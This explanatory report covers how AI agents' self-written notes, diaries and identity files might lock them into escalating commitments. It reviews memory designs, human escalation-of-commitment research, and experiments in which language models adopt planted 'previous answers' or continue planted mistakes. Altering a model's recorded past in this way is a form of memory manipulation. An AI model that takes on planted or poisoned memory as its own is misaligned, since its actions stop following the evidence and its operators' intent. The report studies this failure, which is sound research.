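# How persistent self-written memory can lock long-running AI agents into escalating commitments

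## What is self-written memory, and what would it mean for it to trap an agent?

Self-written memory is text that an AI agent writes, which its software stores outside the model and later gives back to it. An agent here means a language model running in a loop, with tools that let it act and see the results. It might search the web, edit files or place orders. Agents that run for days or weeks produce more history than a model can take in at once, so developers have them keep notes, diaries and sometimes descriptions of themselves, and include some of that text in the model's input before it acts again. Two research systems from 2023, Reflexion and Generative Agents, established this approach, and commercial products were using it by 2026. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes IBM agents that write one to three short lessons after a run and read them back in later ones. It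 also mentions Anthropic's "dreaming", a feature for consolidation, which means rewriting many memories into fewer, shorter or more general ones.

Notes can keep an agent from repeating its mistakes, but they may also commit the agent to those mistakes. On this hypothesis, an agent that reads its own account of earlier choices will defend those choices, put more into them when they go badly and, in the worst case, act against its own interests. The extreme example discussed is a simulated agent that voted for its own deletion. The idea comes from research on people, who sometimes put money or effort into a failing project because they have already chosen it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Researchers have tested parts of the hypothesis on language models, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

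### Why a model keeps nothing between calls

A language model on its own carries nothing over from one use to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and answering a question does not change them. A chatbot appears to remember the previous message because its software resends the earlier conversation with each new message. The model's context is all the text it receives for one output. The harness is the code that assembles the context, runs the tools and saves the results.

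An agent's past can therefore affect its next action only through text in the context or through changes in the world that the agent can observe. An experimenter who swaps one diary entry for another changes the record of the past that the model works from. Psychologists don't have this control over a person's memory, and having it makes the hypothesis unusually easy to test.

Developers can also train the model further on its own experience, but van Duijn and colleagues consider this too slow for most applications, and most deployed agents use stores of text that a person can inspect. The harness can't resend everything, because the context has a maximum size and, with the standard design, the computation grows with the square of its length. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) adds that models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material from either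 end. Some part of the system therefore has to select which parts of the past to put back into the context.

### Once round the loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes a small example of the whole cycle. An agent in a simulated household, which it can perceive and change only through text, has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, then reaches desk 1, which holds both the mug and a lamp. It takes the mug and leaves to look for a lamp. At desk 2, which has none, it tries twice to switch one on, and the trial fails.

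The model then writes in a note that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp is on desk 1, and that the agent should go there next time. The harness stores the note and adds it to the context for the second trial. The agent goes to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

The note recorded where the lamp stood and a diagnosis that the agent had failed because it took the mug first. Only the lamp's location seems to have helped, since the agent took the mug first again in the second trial and succeeded. Nothing in the loop separates facts from diagnoses, so after a success the doubtful diagnosis stays in the note beside the useful fact.

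Du puts the loop into two equations, here with t for the current step:

a(t) = π( x(t), R(M(t), x(t)), g(t) )

M(t+1) = U( M(t), x(t), a(t), o(t), r(t) )

The model π chooses an action a from the current input x, whatever the retrieval step R returns from memory M, and the agent's goals g. An updating step U then produces the next state of memory from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback o and any reward or score r. U can summarise, merge, rank and delete entries as well as add them.

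Substituting the second equation into the first shows that tomorrow's action depends on today's. Today's action affects tomorrow's through the world, since the mug is now in the agent's hand, and through what the agent wrote about the action. That record can still affect what the agent does after the world has changed, which is why Du warns that one bad entry can spoil many later steps. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes the same circularity as a possible feedback loop in which stored content shapes the runs that produce the next stored content.

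### Three kinds of stored text

An episodic record is a dated log of what the agent saw, said and did, without interpretation. The classic example is the "memory stream" in *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation of a small town in which a language model played 25 characters. Every observation went into the stream with a time stamp. Since the stream soon outgrew the context, the software scored each entry whenever a character had to act, and passed on the highest-scoring ones that fitted:

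score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the entry. The model rates each entry's importance from 1 to 10 when it first stores it; tidying a room got 2, and asking someone out got 8. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the present situation. The software rescales all three to between 0 and 1 and weights them equally.

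Two details of this formula matter for lock-in. First, it measures recency from an entry's last *retrieval*, so an entry that the agent hasn't retrieved for a week has a raw recency of 0.43, while one retrieved yesterday has 0.89, however old it is. Retrieving an entry therefore makes it easier to retrieve again. Second, the importance score is fixed when the entry is written. Suppose an old conclusion scores 0.6 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, for a total of 2.4. A new observation that contradicts it, but looked minor when it was recorded, might score 1.0, 0.2 and 0.9, for a total of 2.1. If there is room for only one of them, the agent retrieves the old conclusion.

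A reflective note is the agent's own summary, lesson or diary entry about its experience. The characters in *Generative Agents* wrote such notes two or three times a day, whenever the importance scores of recent events totaled more than 150. The model received the last 100 entries and proposed three questions they could answer. The software retrieved material on each question, and the model drew conclusions from it, citing the entries it relied on. These conclusions went into the same memory stream as plain observations, where they could be retrieved on the same terms and used as evidence for further conclusions. Reflexion kept only the last one to three notes and gave the model all of them on its next attempt, without any search. Systems that consolidate their notes also risk what *KEEPER* (2026) calls self-consistency bias, in which a false claim survives successive rewrites because it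 was already in the notes.

In early experiments, reflective notes helped agents on some tasks. Shinn and colleagues' agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks, a gain of 22 percentage points over the same agent without notes. On 50 hard programming problems, the base model solved 60 per cent, and adding both notes and automatic tests of the code raised this to 68. Notes without the tests lowered it to 52, because the agent could not tell whether its program already worked and went on making harmful edits. In a simulated web shop, which required more varied searching, the notes did not help, and the researchers stopped after four trials without improvement. They warned that the method can settle into a poor solution and stay there. In the simulated town study, a hundred people ranked the characters' interview answers by believability, and the full system ranked above versions without reflection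 or without any memory. A character who clings to a mistaken opinion can still be believable, so this kind of test would be unlikely to detect lock-in.

An identity file is stored text that describes who the agent is and what it values. The simulated town used a precursor to this. At regular intervals, the software retrieved entries about a character's core traits, occupation and feelings about recent progress, had the model condense them into a paragraph, and used that paragraph in many later prompts. OpenClaw, a personal assistant program, stores this kind of description in files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that SOUL.md holds the agent's persona and the limits on its behaviour, IDENTITY.md holds its name and self-description, and MEMORY.md holds its preferences, durable facts and key decisions. MEMORY.md is strictly a file of curated notes, but the program adds all three files to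 the context on every turn, up to a default of 20,000 characters each, without first selecting them for relevance. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of OpenClaw, treats the identity files and the system prompt built from them as the agent's configured identity and behavioural policy.

According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the developer's software controls which files enter the context, but the model can write the contents of the start-up files. The agent can therefore move a sentence about one bad week from a log it rarely consults into a description it reads before everything it does.

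An agent's self-description can change as well as harden. Isabella, a café owner in the simulated town, accepted so many of her neighbours' suggestions for a party that she came to profess an interest in English literature. The forum post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* allows for movement in either direction. The post argues that a stored belief can change how an agent applies its values even if the values stay the same. For example, an agent that concludes that "people" includes some animals will apply a rule about helping people differently. Repeated reflection might then make the agent's values more coherent, which could be good or bad. When the post was written, its author knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, but OpenClaw now comes close.

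### What the 2026 surveys describe as current

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most memories built on retrieval still use the 2023 scoring rule, and traces the instruction files of modern coding agents back to the same principle, that the agent manages its own memory. The amount of processing between an event and its memory entry has changed. In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish storage of whole runs, reflection that corrects a single run, and "experience", meaning general rules extracted from many similar runs. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) instead sorts long-term memory by content, into past events, general facts, reusable strategies and user preferences. For lock-in, an entry's content matters less than how much processing separates it from the event, because a general rule without its supporting cases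 gives a later reader little to check.

Systems also differ in how they control memory. Du describes some that follow fixed rules, such as summarising every so many turns, some in which the model itself calls commands to store and search, and some that learn through training when to do so. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works and found that the literature focused more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing it, recovering from errors or discarding it. They warn that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in retrieval.

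### The three links in the claim

For memory to trap an agent in an escalating commitment, three things have to happen:

1. Bias: notes tilt the next decision towards past ones.
2. Raised stakes: the biased decision commits more money, effort or risk than the one before.
3. Failed correction: evidence against the course does not change it.

People who discuss the subject easily confuse these, so an example may help distinguish them. An agent buys stock for a small online shop and has chosen supplier A over supplier B.

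Bias can occur by itself. If the agent's diary describes supplier A as dependable, the agent may choose A when two suppliers quote identical terms. The order is no bigger than before, and the agent moves to B after two late deliveries. The stakes can also rise without a diary. An agent that sees only an open order with A that has arrived short may double the next one to fill the gap, then cancel when that fails too. Correction can fail by itself if a standing order with A renews every week at the same size while complaints about A's goods accumulate in a log that is never retrieved. The shop keeps buying bad stock, even though no note favours A and the stakes never rise.

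In the full trap, the three reinforce one another. The diary sways the agent towards ordering from A. The agent responds to a late delivery by placing a larger order and writing an entry on why A deserves another chance, then reads the next complaint in light of that entry.

Evidence for one step is therefore weak evidence for the whole process. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) isolates bias. The experimenters attach a random outcome to a scripted decision of known quality and have a model write a lesson from it. Copies of the same model then receive the same evidence, some with the lesson and some without, so any systematic difference between them must come from the remembered lesson. But because this difference is in a single choice, it cannot show that stakes rise over a series of choices.

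An agent can fail to correct a wrong memory in two ways, which need different fixes. In Ding and colleagues' example, the correcting evidence exists, but the agent relies on an older summary. In one of Du's examples, the evidence is never produced. The agent wrongly concludes that a certain software service always fails with a certain setting and avoids that setting from then on, so it never makes the call that would prove it wrong. Better retrieval would help the first agent but not the second, which has to try the call again.

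Escalation is the hardest step to explain by the memory mechanism alone, because nothing in the two equations makes a commitment grow. An agent can keep repeating a bad note for months without investing more each time. For the commitment to escalate, something else must make the agent respond to setbacks by investing more, such as a tendency in the model or an instruction from its owner.

### Lock-in and useful persistence

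Lock-in is a state in which earlier choices keep determining later ones even though the evidence now favours a change. The condition about evidence is essential because letting earlier choices determine later ones is most of what memory does for an agent. Without a stored plan, a student in the simulated town would eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one. Du describes a debugging assistant without memory that every Monday retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday. He also cites a benchmark of linked tasks over several sessions, in which completion fell from over 80 per cent to about 45 per cent when a long context alone replaced an active memory. Luo and colleagues list keeping goals steady among the main reasons for giving agents memory, since a model that picks the best-looking step each time tends to drift from its objective.

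In the shop example, whether the agent should stay with supplier A depends on how many orders remain. Suppose that setting up an account with supplier B costs 200 dollars, and that A's late deliveries cost the shop 15 dollars more per order than B's would. Switching then saves money only if at least fourteen orders remain. Staying with A wastes 250 dollars if thirty orders remain, while switching wastes 50 dollars if only ten do. An agent that stays places another order with A in either case, so an observer who saw only the orders could not tell the trapped agent from the sensible one. An agent that changed supplier after every late parcel would spend the 200 dollars even though the delay may have been bad luck.

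Money already spent on A is not part of this sum. The diary should affect the sum only by improving the estimates. If it shows that both late parcels fell in the week of a postal strike, the figure of 15 dollars is too high and the agent has a reason to stay with A. A record only that the agent has always stayed with A changes neither side of the comparison, so it should not affect the decision.

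## What does research on people show about written commitments and failing projects?

People sometimes treat an earlier choice as a reason to repeat it, even when the record of that choice contains no useful information. Psychologists have three main explanations for why people change their beliefs to match their actions, one of which doesn't involve feelings. These explanations lead to different predictions about someone who rereads their own earlier writing.

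### Three explanations of falling into line

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and acts conflict, and that this discomfort moves them to change one or the other. Since they can't undo a past act, they usually change the belief. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that a dull task had been fun. The students who got one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got twenty. Festinger's explanation was that twenty dollars was enough to justify the lie, while the students who got only one dollar had to ease the conflict by deciding that the task hadn't been so dull.

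A human owner of the online shop in the supplier example might choose supplier A and write in her diary that A is dependable. A month later, after two late deliveries, she rereads the entry. On Festinger's theory, she feels uncomfortable because the entry reminds her of a choice that now conflicts with the evidence. She may decide that the delays were trivial or that she had little say in the choice, or she may admit that she was wrong. The pressure to defend A should be strongest if she chose A freely.

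Elliot Aronson narrowed the theory in *Dissonance Theory: Progress and Problems* (1968). He argued that the conflict that matters is between an act and the person's idea of themselves. Most people think they are competent and decent, so a foolish or dishonest act troubles them. An owner who prides herself on judging suppliers will therefore defend the diary entry, while one who thinks she judges them poorly has much less to defend and can change supplier without much trouble.

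In *Self-Perception* (1967), Daryl Bem argued that people learn their own attitudes partly as an outsider would, by looking at what they do and in what circumstances. His explanation does not rely on discomfort. The owner reads that she praised A, sees that nobody made her do it, and infers that she must trust A. The entry should sway her most when she has little else to go on, perhaps because months have passed and she has forgotten her reasons. Bem described Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess the students' attitudes. Their guesses followed the same pattern as the students' real ratings, although the outsiders had not lied and had nothing to feel uncomfortable about.

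In Bem's account, the owner infers a fact about herself, which gives her a reason to order from A only if her trust in A had some basis.

Festinger's and Bem's theories both suggest that free choice should matter. Someone acting under orders has an excuse, which removes the discomfort, and the act is also poor evidence of what they think. Psychologists have usually tested this with the "induced-compliance" procedure, in which participants write an essay for a position they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some participants that taking part is voluntary and tells the others to write the essay. Earlier studies typically reported that people who felt free moved closer to the position in their essay.

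Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this test with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The 1983 experiment they based it on had only ten students in each group and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. The replication found no significant difference between people given high choice and people given low choice, but it did find one between people who had argued against their own view and people who had written about something neutral.

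So writing the essay changed attitudes, but without the supposed sign of dissonance. The result is also a problem for Bem's account, because his observer should discount an essay that someone wrote under instruction. A simpler possible explanation is that participants found some of their own arguments convincing. That wouldn't require discomfort or any conclusion about oneself, and a diary full of arguments for supplier A could persuade its reader in the same way.

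### Judgments on an erasable pad and on paper

The closest human test of a lasting written record is an experiment on judging the length of lines. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, adapted a procedure by the psychologist Solomon Asch for 101 students in New York. Each student had the easy task of saying which of three lines matched a fourth. But the student first learned three other people's answers, which were unanimous and plainly wrong on 12 of the 18 cards in a series.

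In one version, partitions separated the students, who answered by pressing buttons. Lights on a panel appeared to show the others' answers, but an assistant secretly controlled them. Each student did one series with the lines in view and one from memory, which gave 24 chances to copy a wrong answer. Some students wrote down their own judgment before seeing the others' answers. The table gives the results for this version.

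| Before seeing the others' answers, the student | Students | Average number of mistakes copied from the others |
|---|---|---|
| wrote nothing | 13 | 5.92 |
| wrote on an erasable pad, and wiped it after each card | 11 | 3.90 |
| wrote on unsigned paper, and later threw it away | 11 | 1.37 |
| wrote on signed paper, and handed it in | 13 | 1.38 |

Writing on the erasable pad cut the copied mistakes by about a third, and writing on paper cut them by more than three quarters. Signing the paper made no further difference. When students sat face to face with the experimenter's accomplices, those who signed copied slightly more mistakes than those who didn't, 2.52 compared with 1.67.

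The reminder alone can't explain why paper worked so much better than the pad, because students could see their judgment of the current card in both cases. Deutsch and Gerard's "hunch" was that students felt someone might see what they had put on paper, even though the experimenter had told them that nobody would collect it. Students using the pad had only their own wish to be consistent to hold them to their judgment.

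By the tenth card, a student with paper also had nine earlier judgments on the sheet, while a student with a pad had none. This growing record may have strengthened the habit of sticking to one's own answer. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the record from that of an imagined audience, and the difference matters for AI agents. If the imagined audience caused the effect, an agent's private log should have little influence unless the agent expects someone to read it. If the growing record caused it, any agent that keeps a log could be affected. An experimenter could separate the two with a permanent record that only the student would ever see, or with a sheet that the student hands over and loses sight of after every card.

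Another result suggests that people's earlier behavior affects what they do later. Students who began with the harder series, in which they judged the lines from memory, copied an average of 5.71 mistakes over both series, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard thought that once students had given in, they gave in more easily later. The students may also have come to trust the others more, or their own eyes less.

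The groups were small. The written record also helped the students, because their own judgments were nearly always right and the others' were wrong. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that the pad helped by keeping students from misremembering what they had first thought. Nobody wrote down a wrong answer and then met reliable evidence against it, as an agent with a bad note would. The experiment shows that writing down answers makes people less likely to change them, but not whether people would hold on as firmly to a written mistake.

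### Staw's investment task

The standard experiment on failing projects is Staw (1976), *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. Each business student played a senior executive at a company with falling profits. The students read ten years of sales and earnings for two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, and had to give one of them 10 million dollars for research and development. They then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years, and divided another 20 million dollars between the two divisions as they liked.

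Staw varied who made the first choice and how it turned out, which gave four groups. Half the participants made the choice themselves and had to write a brief justification of it, while the rest read that another executive had made it. Within each half, some learned that the chosen division had recovered while the other division declined, and some learned the opposite. Staw's participants put their names on every page, as Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) note in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, which adapts the task for a language model.

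Among the 119 participants who had made the first choice, those with bad results put about 13.0 million dollars, or 64.8 per cent of the new money, into the division they had originally picked. Those with good results put in 9.2 million, or 46.0 per cent. The tendency to put more into a division after bad results was weaker among people who had inherited the first choice. The company had already spent the same 10 million in every group, so the earlier spending alone cannot explain the effect of responsibility. The usual explanation is self-justification, in which people who caused a failure invest more in the hope of proving that they were right.

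Escalation in this experiment means giving a failing division a larger *share* of a fixed sum. The board raised that sum from 10 to 20 million, and each participant made only one follow-up decision. The result is therefore better evidence on whether people defend a bad choice than on whether they keep increasing their commitment. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) cites earlier studies in which escalation appeared at first but did not persist when the bad news continued.

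Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's original case materials and changed the investment from research to advertising or product design. They ran seven comparisons with 365 participants, all of whom had made the first choice themselves. In five of the seven, people put slightly less into their original division after bad results than after good ones. Across all seven, the average share was 54.1 per cent after bad results and 55.2 per cent after good ones. Armstrong and colleagues also describe an earlier replication that kept the research setting and repeated only the case in which Staw's effect was strongest. Its 96 participants put 46 per cent into the failing project, compared with 64.8 per cent in Staw's study.

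In *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) tried to replicate Staw's study with a nearly word-for-word Polish translation of his text. They analysed answers from 365 people, about 50% more than in the original study. Participants gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice. Neither skill with numbers nor a habit of careful thinking predicted escalation.

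Białek and colleagues left out the written justification because they reasoned that justifying a choice also makes people remember the case better, which would muddle the comparison. The results of Armstrong and colleagues count against the possibility that the writing was what had committed Staw's participants. In their first experiment, 79 business students briefly explained their choice in writing, and they put 57.8 per cent into their original division after bad results and 58.8 per cent after good ones. A short written explanation was evidently not enough to produce escalation. But the students handed in their explanations before the second part, and the procedure did not include rereading them, whereas an agent rereads its notes.

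Białek and colleagues list two replications that did find escalation, one in simulated management decisions and another among German but not Chinese participants. The preregistered study *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. The effect seems to be real in some settings, but it is too unreliable in people for us to expect a machine to copy it.

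Even where the effect appears, its cause may be preference rather than self-justification. People who choose a division usually think it is the better one, while people who inherit the choice include many who would have picked the other, so the two groups differ in preference as well as responsibility. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) separated these factors in two experiments. Participants who had inherited a choice they agreed with reinvested about as much as those who had made it, and responsibility had no effect beyond that of preference. On this account, people may stay with a failing project because they still believe in it, for the same reasons they chose it.

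### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that no later decision can recover, like the money already spent on supplier A. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested whether such costs influence people who buy theatre tickets. Sixty people buying season tickets at a university theatre were randomly charged the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. All of them could see the same plays, and none could get their money back. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, while both discount groups used about 3.3. In the second half the difference was no longer reliable, which suggests that the influence of a past payment can fade.

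In another of their tests, participants had to say whether an imaginary company should spend a last million dollars on a plane that radar could not detect, although a competitor already had a better one. When the company had spent nine million on the project, 41 of 48 people said yes, compared with 10 of 60 when the project was a new proposal.

People's answers to hypothetical cases may be a poor guide to what they do. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse in a task where they had to act. This casts some doubt on testing an AI agent by describing a business case to it and asking what it would do.

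Researchers have proposed many other causes of escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, compared the main theories by statistically combining the results of many studies. Causes proposed in the wider literature include a project being nearly finished, an urge to act after bad news, and the gambler's belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. Others depend on a person's position in an organisation. A manager whose career would suffer if they admitted failure may have good personal reasons to keep a project going, even though the firm loses by it. An AI agent would have no such reasons unless its instructions or training gave it something comparable to a career.

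### When it is reasonable to carry on

All of this assumes that the people who carried on were making a mistake. Michael Bowen challenged that assumption in *The Escalation Phenomenon Reconsidered* (1987), arguing that bad results are often ambiguous and that someone who invests again may be facing a real dilemma. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the right division to invest in is the one with the higher expected return on the *new* money, and that Staw's case did not contain the information needed to work that out. Participants could have defended either choice, so the differences Staw found between groups do not show that anyone decided badly.

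Many participants noticed the problem. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, 61 per cent wanted more information. The original instructions assured people that they had enough information, but Armstrong and colleagues left this out of their second experiment because they "saw no reason to mislead them".

A made-up calculation shows how one bad result can leave a sensible investor in place. Suppose that she starts out 70 per cent confident that a research project is sound. Research pays off slowly, so suppose that even a sound project has a 50 per cent chance of showing a loss at the first review, while an unsound one has an 80 per cent chance. If the review shows a loss, her confidence should become

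0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.59

If she needs better than even odds to continue, she should invest again. If a second review, with the same chances, also shows a loss, her confidence should fall to 0.48, and she should stop.

Armstrong and colleagues cite a pattern in which escalation fades as bad news accumulates, as one would expect from people who reason this way. In their own advertising experiments, only two comparisons leaned toward Staw's result, and both used quarterly figures, which gave the investment little time to work. The differences were too small to be statistically significant, so this is at most a hint. Still, one reinvestment after one loss is weak evidence of lock-in in a person or an agent. A series of decisions would provide better evidence if the right estimate were known and had clearly become unfavorable to the project.

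### What each explanation would require of a machine

For Festinger's theory to apply to an AI agent, the agent would need an internal state that functions as discomfort does in people. This state would have to arise when the agent's record conflicted with new evidence, push the agent to remove the conflict, and subside once the conflict was gone. The prediction would be the same whether or not the agent felt anything. If an agent kept buying from supplier A because of favorable notes about A, that alone would not show that it had such a state. The traditional sign is a stronger effect after a free choice, but this is hard to rely on now that 39 laboratories have failed to find it in people.

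Aronson's version requires the agent to have a view of itself and to avoid departing from it. An identity file contains such a view. An experimenter could leave the diary unchanged and edit only this file, replacing a description of the agent as a shrewd judge of suppliers with one that describes it as often wrong about them. Aronson's theory predicts that the agent will then defend supplier A less, but that result would also have a much simpler explanation, which is that the agent takes the new description as advice to be less confident.

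Self-perception requires the least of the agent, which only has to read its record, infer what it prefers and act accordingly. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so an agent reading last week's diary is close to the position of Bem's outside observer. Other things can also influence its choice, including leanings from its training and any evidence in its context. So if Bem's account is right, the diary should matter most when the suppliers look evenly matched, and less if it records that the shop's owner ordered the agent to choose A.

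An agent might also follow its diary because it believes the diary is accurate. Deutsch and Gerard called this informational influence, which means accepting information from another source as evidence about reality. They pointed out that a measuring instrument can influence people this way without social pressure. To distinguish this from self-perception, an experimenter could give the agent the same diary under another agent's name. If the agent follows it just as closely, it is using the diary as information about suppliers. If it follows the diary more closely when the diary is its own, it is responding partly to authorship.

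Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' finding means that tests of AI agents need another control. A model that chose supplier A yesterday will probably choose A again today from the same figures, with or without a diary, because it is the same model. The fair comparison is with a fresh copy that sees the same figures and also favours A, but has no record of having chosen it. Psychologists can't copy people, so they approximated this comparison with participants who happened to agree with someone else's choice.

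None of these comparisons explains why an agent would raise the stakes. Self-justification offers a direct reason, since a larger order is another chance to prove that the first was right. Self-perception explains why someone repeats a choice, but not why the next order is bigger. It could explain the increase if each larger order became further evidence of how much the person trusts the supplier. An owner who reads that she doubled her order after a late delivery may conclude that she must trust A a great deal, and double it again. This loop is a conjecture even for people. Staw's participants made only one decision after the bad news, and Deutsch and Gerard's had no stakes to raise.

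## Do language models stick to their own earlier choices?

Many language models are more likely to repeat an answer when they can see that they gave it. The effect is strong in several models from 2024 and 2025 but much weaker in most of the newer models researchers have compared with them. There is little evidence that models also escalate their commitments, because nearly all the experiments allow only one revision.

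In these experiments the earlier choice is usually in the model's context, either because it happened in the same conversation or because the experimenter inserted a sentence about it. The model doesn't have to write a note, store it and retrieve it days later. The results therefore mostly concern bias, the step in which a record of past choices influences the next one, when the model can hardly overlook that record.

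### Four possible causes

Suppose an agent's context includes the sentence "You chose supplier A last week", and the agent chooses A again. The sentence could have influenced this choice in at least four ways.

1. Continuation: a model learns by predicting how text goes on, and text that has favoured A usually goes on favouring it. On this explanation it shouldn't matter who wrote the text.
2. Evidence: the agent takes the earlier choice as a sign that A is good, as it might take a colleague's recommendation. The choice should then carry less weight if its source is unreliable, or if the agent can easily check the answer.
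3. Character: the model has learned how people in stories and reports behave, and it plays the buyer whom the context describes. A different description of that buyer should change the decision, even if the facts about the suppliers stay the same.
4. Justification: the agent defends A because it was responsible for choosing it. The effect should be stronger after a free choice than after an order, and should show most clearly when the choice has turned out badly.

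Several of these can operate at once. Under Bem's self-perception theory, for instance, the agent would use its record as evidence of what kind of buyer it is and then act in character.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

An experimenter can hide a model's first answer from it by leaving the answer out of the next prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities.

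Gemma first chose one of two latitudes. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed Gemma its answer or replaced the answer with "xx". The prompt also included advice from a fictional model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, contradicted it or was blank. Gemma could then keep its answer or change it.

Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when that answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the answer, the figures were 85.0 and 39.2 per cent. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues also calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in it by 21 percentage points, although the answer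 contained no new information about the city.

Sticking to an answer can be right, so the researchers compared Gemma with an ideal reasoner. Suppose that a model has confidence p in its answer, and that an adviser with accuracy q disagrees. The model's confidence should become

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

If a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, the model should become 63 per cent sure and keep its answer. It should switch only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched far too readily. Against a 70 per cent accurate adviser, it switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was about 96 per cent or higher. Advice that is right 50 per cent of the time is no better than a coin toss and should not change the model's answer, but Gemma usually switched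 even then unless its confidence was above 77 per cent.

Seeing its first answer offset this weakness but made Gemma overconfident when the advice was blank. After contrary advice, its confidence in that answer averaged 30 points below the ideal when the answer was hidden and about 9 points above it when the answer was visible. After blank advice, its confidence was almost exactly ideal when the answer was hidden and 21 points too high when it was visible. Gemma gave way more often to advisers with higher stated accuracy, whether or not it could see its first answer.

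In the crudest form of continuation, a model would copy its earlier answer without looking at the question again. Kumaran and colleagues tested for this by asking a model which of two numbers was even, a task too easy to get wrong. In some trials they replaced the model's earlier answer with the wrong number. The model changed these planted answers 74.5 per cent of the time and its real answers 8.8 per cent of the time, so it was evidently rereading the question. The result fits the evidence explanation, in which a past answer counts for less when the model can check it, but it also fits a weaker form of continuation that clear knowledge can outweigh.

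GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering, also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all, so the researchers could not analyse it further.

A model can also continue a pattern of mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a table that paired words with numbers, and asked them on each turn to look up some words and update a running total. The task took no planning or outside knowledge. When the researchers changed more of the earlier answers to wrong ones, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families made more mistakes on later turns. The researchers scored each update separately, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn did not count as a new error. Larger models were no less susceptible,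 but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem.

Continuation explains this result, and so does character, if the model carries on as the careless bookkeeper in the history. Justification is a poor explanation, because getting the next sum wrong does nothing to defend the old one. The old mistake also isn't evidence that the next total should be wrong.

### Whether it matters who gave the answer

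An experimenter can separate continuation from the other causes by keeping the earlier answer the same and changing its supposed author. Wang and Koch (2026) did this in *Beyond Sycophancy* with 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether someone may break a promise to prevent serious harm to others. Each model answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then repeated the dilemma with a sentence that presented one of the other six positions as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted how often the model then gave the planted position a higher probability than its original answer.

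GPT-4o adopted the planted position in 91 per cent of trials when the sentence attributed it to GPT-4o itself, 44 per cent when it named the user and 17 per cent when it named another AI. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 80, 61 and 49 per cent. Qwen-2.5, a small 7-billion-parameter model, adopted every position attributed to itself or the user and 61 per cent of those attributed to another AI. Continuation can explain why a planted answer has some influence, but not why the influence differs so much between answers with identical content.

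Wang and Koch traced most of the difference to the word "your". On 20 of the dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted 80.6 per cent of the planted positions when the sentence began with "Note that your previous answer was", and 13.3 per cent when they removed "your". When they kept "your" but removed "Note that", the rate was 24.2 per cent. In Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough by itself, while none of these changes affected GPT-5.4.

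The table compares the eight models in a companion test that introduced the planted answer as a memory, an instruction or a suggestion. The middle column covers only answers introduced as memories. For the last column, Wang and Koch took every planted answer that a model had adopted, argued for the model's original answer and counted how often the model kept the planted one.

| Model | Planted "previous answers" that the model adopted | Adopted answers that survived a counterargument |
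|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 26% |
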